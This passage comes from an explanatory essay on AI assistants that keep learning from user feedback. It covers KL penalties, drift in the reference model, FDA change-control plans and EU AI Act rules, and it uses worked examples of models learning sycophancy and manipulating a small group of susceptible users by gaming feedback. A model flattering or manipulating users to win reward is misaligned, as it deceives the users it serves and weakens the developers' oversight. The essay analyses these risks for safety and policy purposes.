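If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

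π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Suppose that the trusted version flatters users in 10% of its answers, and that a flattering answer earns a reward of 1 and a candid one earns 0. With β = 1, training raises the share of flattering answers to 23%. With β = 0.1, almost every answer is flattering. The penalty is therefore a weak defence against a common fault that users like. It works much better against bizarre ways of getting a high score, which the trusted version hardly ever shows. If the trusted version produces a particular kind of gibberish once in a million answers, and that gibberish also earns a reward of 1, then after training with β = 1 it still appears fewer than three times in a million.

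The KL penalty doesn't specially protect small groups either. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, changing the answers they get adds little to the average penalty, but it adds proportionally little to the average reward too. The best trade-off for those users is therefore the same as if they made up the whole user base. A developer who watches only the average KL might see hardly any change.

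The choice of trusted version matters most when the developer updates the system repeatedly. The developer can keep the original as the trusted version or switch to the latest release each time. The table continues the example with β = 1.

| Update | Flattery if the reference stays the same | Flattery if each release becomes the next reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
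| 4 | 23% | 86% |

If a limit on learning is measured from a reference version that is updated as the system learns, each change can be small while the total change has no limit. A fixed reference does limit the total, but it also holds back the improvements that learning was meant to bring, and this problem grows as the reference gets older.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the penalty using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty didn't measurably improve quality as scored by the larger model. It worked much like stopping the training early, which is useful but doesn't make a misleading reward more accurate.

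### Not learning from users

A developer can also keep users' reactions out of training altogether. This prevents the faults that come from training on feedback, including poisoned ratings, rewards for flattery and the gaming of live feedback, but the system's behavior can still change in response to what is in its context. To prevent that too, the developer would have to switch off memory and search and keep sessions short, which would remove much of what people now use assistants for.

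The developer also loses users' corrections and complaints. Paying people to write and rate answers can replace some of this feedback, as it did for Meta. But paid reviewers can't reproduce the variety of real use, and they see only the answer, not its results.

### Medical devices in the United States

American law lets medical device makers get permission for some changes in advance. Normally a company needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a device that changes every few years, but not one that retrains every month. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency noted that the learning software it had authorized until then was typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result.

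In December 2022, Congress added Section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The company can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The device must be safe and effective without those changes, so a company can't win approval for a poor device by promising that the device will improve as it learns.

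Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, each plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain and test the software, and deliver updates, and it includes the criteria each version must meet. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. The guidance covers both automatic changes and those made by people, whether they apply to a single hospital or to all users. If a new version fails its tests, the company should record the failure and not release that version.

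The 2019 paper illustrates the boundary with software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Retraining it to give fewer false alarms could fall within an agreed plan. If the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the company would need a new review before advertising this, because the device would have a new use.

This approach lets a system learn within a permitted range of changes and uses tests to enforce the limits. It works best when the manufacturer can define better performance and measure it against a known outcome, such as whether the patient did become unstable. Such a plan would be hard to write for a general chatbot, because nobody can list in advance what users will teach it. The FDA also has no authority over most chatbots, since its authority depends on whether a product is intended for a medical purpose. The tests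 in a plan have the same statistical limits as any others, so an approved plan can guarantee a procedure and a standard of evidence, but not that an update will do no harm.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to a much wider range of systems, and its definition of AI mentions that a system may adapt after deployment. The Act's main provisions on continued learning cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or loan and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

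Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which biased outputs may influence the inputs to later operations. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains. Predictive policing software that trains on the arrests it led to is an obvious example. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a system that learns to flatter, because flattery may not count as a biased output. The article also specifies no test and sets no acceptable level of bias.

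Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's plans use the same idea, but review under the Act is often weaker because developers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists, whereas the FDA reviews a company's plan before approving it.

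The Act does not define what it means for a system to continue to learn. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That could include an agent that never changes its weights but consults a growing memory. If regulators read the description more narrowly, a developer could avoid these rules by storing what the system learns from users as text.

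None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It isn't clear how this exemption will apply to a system that keeps learning, because the system won't have had a first assessment in which its developer could list the planned changes.

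The high-risk rules also require developers to monitor their systems after release and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. No deadline therefore applies to a fault that nobody notices.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT are mostly outside the high-risk category, although other parts of the Act apply to them. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability to do so. In its guidelines on these bans, the European Commission recognizes that a model may learn to manipulate people because it can game human feedback, even if nobody intended it. A regulator would still have to prove the manipulation and the harm, and experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a model could manipulate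 and harm only a small group of users.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general models have had separate duties, including testing and assessing large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models that the Act covers. The company also has an older framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but has little to do with learning from users. A small companion chatbot that trains nightly on its users' ratings could fall far below it.

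A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers large social media services. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their recommender systems every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. People can then opt out of personalization, but it will still affect what they see, because publishers will still write for the feed that most people use.

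### Fixed or learning?

Miller and colleagues, who later criticized the release of Tay, argued in 2011 that software should be "boringly predictable" and that the possible gains from letting it modify itself did not justify the enormous risks. By 2017 they were willing to accept learning software if developers controlled the environment in which it first learned, tested and filtered it more than other software, and waited longer before it affected the public. They also said developers should be open about what they don't know, because "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

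Predictability matters most where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. If a system stays fixed, ten years of safe operation are evidence that it will continue to be safe. People who rely on it can learn its weaknesses and work around them, and investigators can reproduce an accident. When a system keeps learning, each update makes past experience with it slightly less relevant.

However, a fixed system is predictable only in that it gives the same answers to the same inputs, and some of those answers become wrong as the world changes. Its failures can also go unnoticed. If the developer never looks at how people react, the original test results still look good while users quietly put up with errors or leave. OpenAI concluded from the sycophancy episode that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

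That is an argument for listening to users, but a developer can do so without training the system on their feedback. Its staff can look for the cause of a complaint, add a test and decide whether the next version needs a fix. This is slower than letting feedback adjust the weights every few hours, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't read everything. But the developer still gets most of the warning about problems, without letting users' approval shape the system.

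Most developers are really choosing how often to change a system. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a system loses s percentage points of accuracy each month after an update, as the world moves on, and each update costs C on average, counting the damage from any fault it introduces. With T months between updates, the average loss is

s·T/2 + C/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/s). Say that accuracy falls by 1 point a month, and that one update in ten introduces a fault that costs 10 points for half a month before a rollback. Then C is 0.5, and the best interval is one month. To justify updating twice as often, the developer would have to cut the expected damage per update to a quarter, by making faults rarer, milder or quicker to find. Cursor's short cycle makes more sense in this light than a similar cycle would for a medical chatbot, because broken code reveals itself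 quickly and its developers also expect each update to improve the model.

The model treats all lost points as equal, regardless of who bears the loss. Miller and colleagues illustrate this problem with a fatal crash in which a Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. That system did not learn, but the crash raises the same problem, because the person in the Tesla had agreed to try the technology and the lorry driver had not. Miller and colleagues propose something like a university ethics board for all learning software that deals with the public. The board would have access to everything the developer knows about the system and, especially, to what the developer doesn't know.
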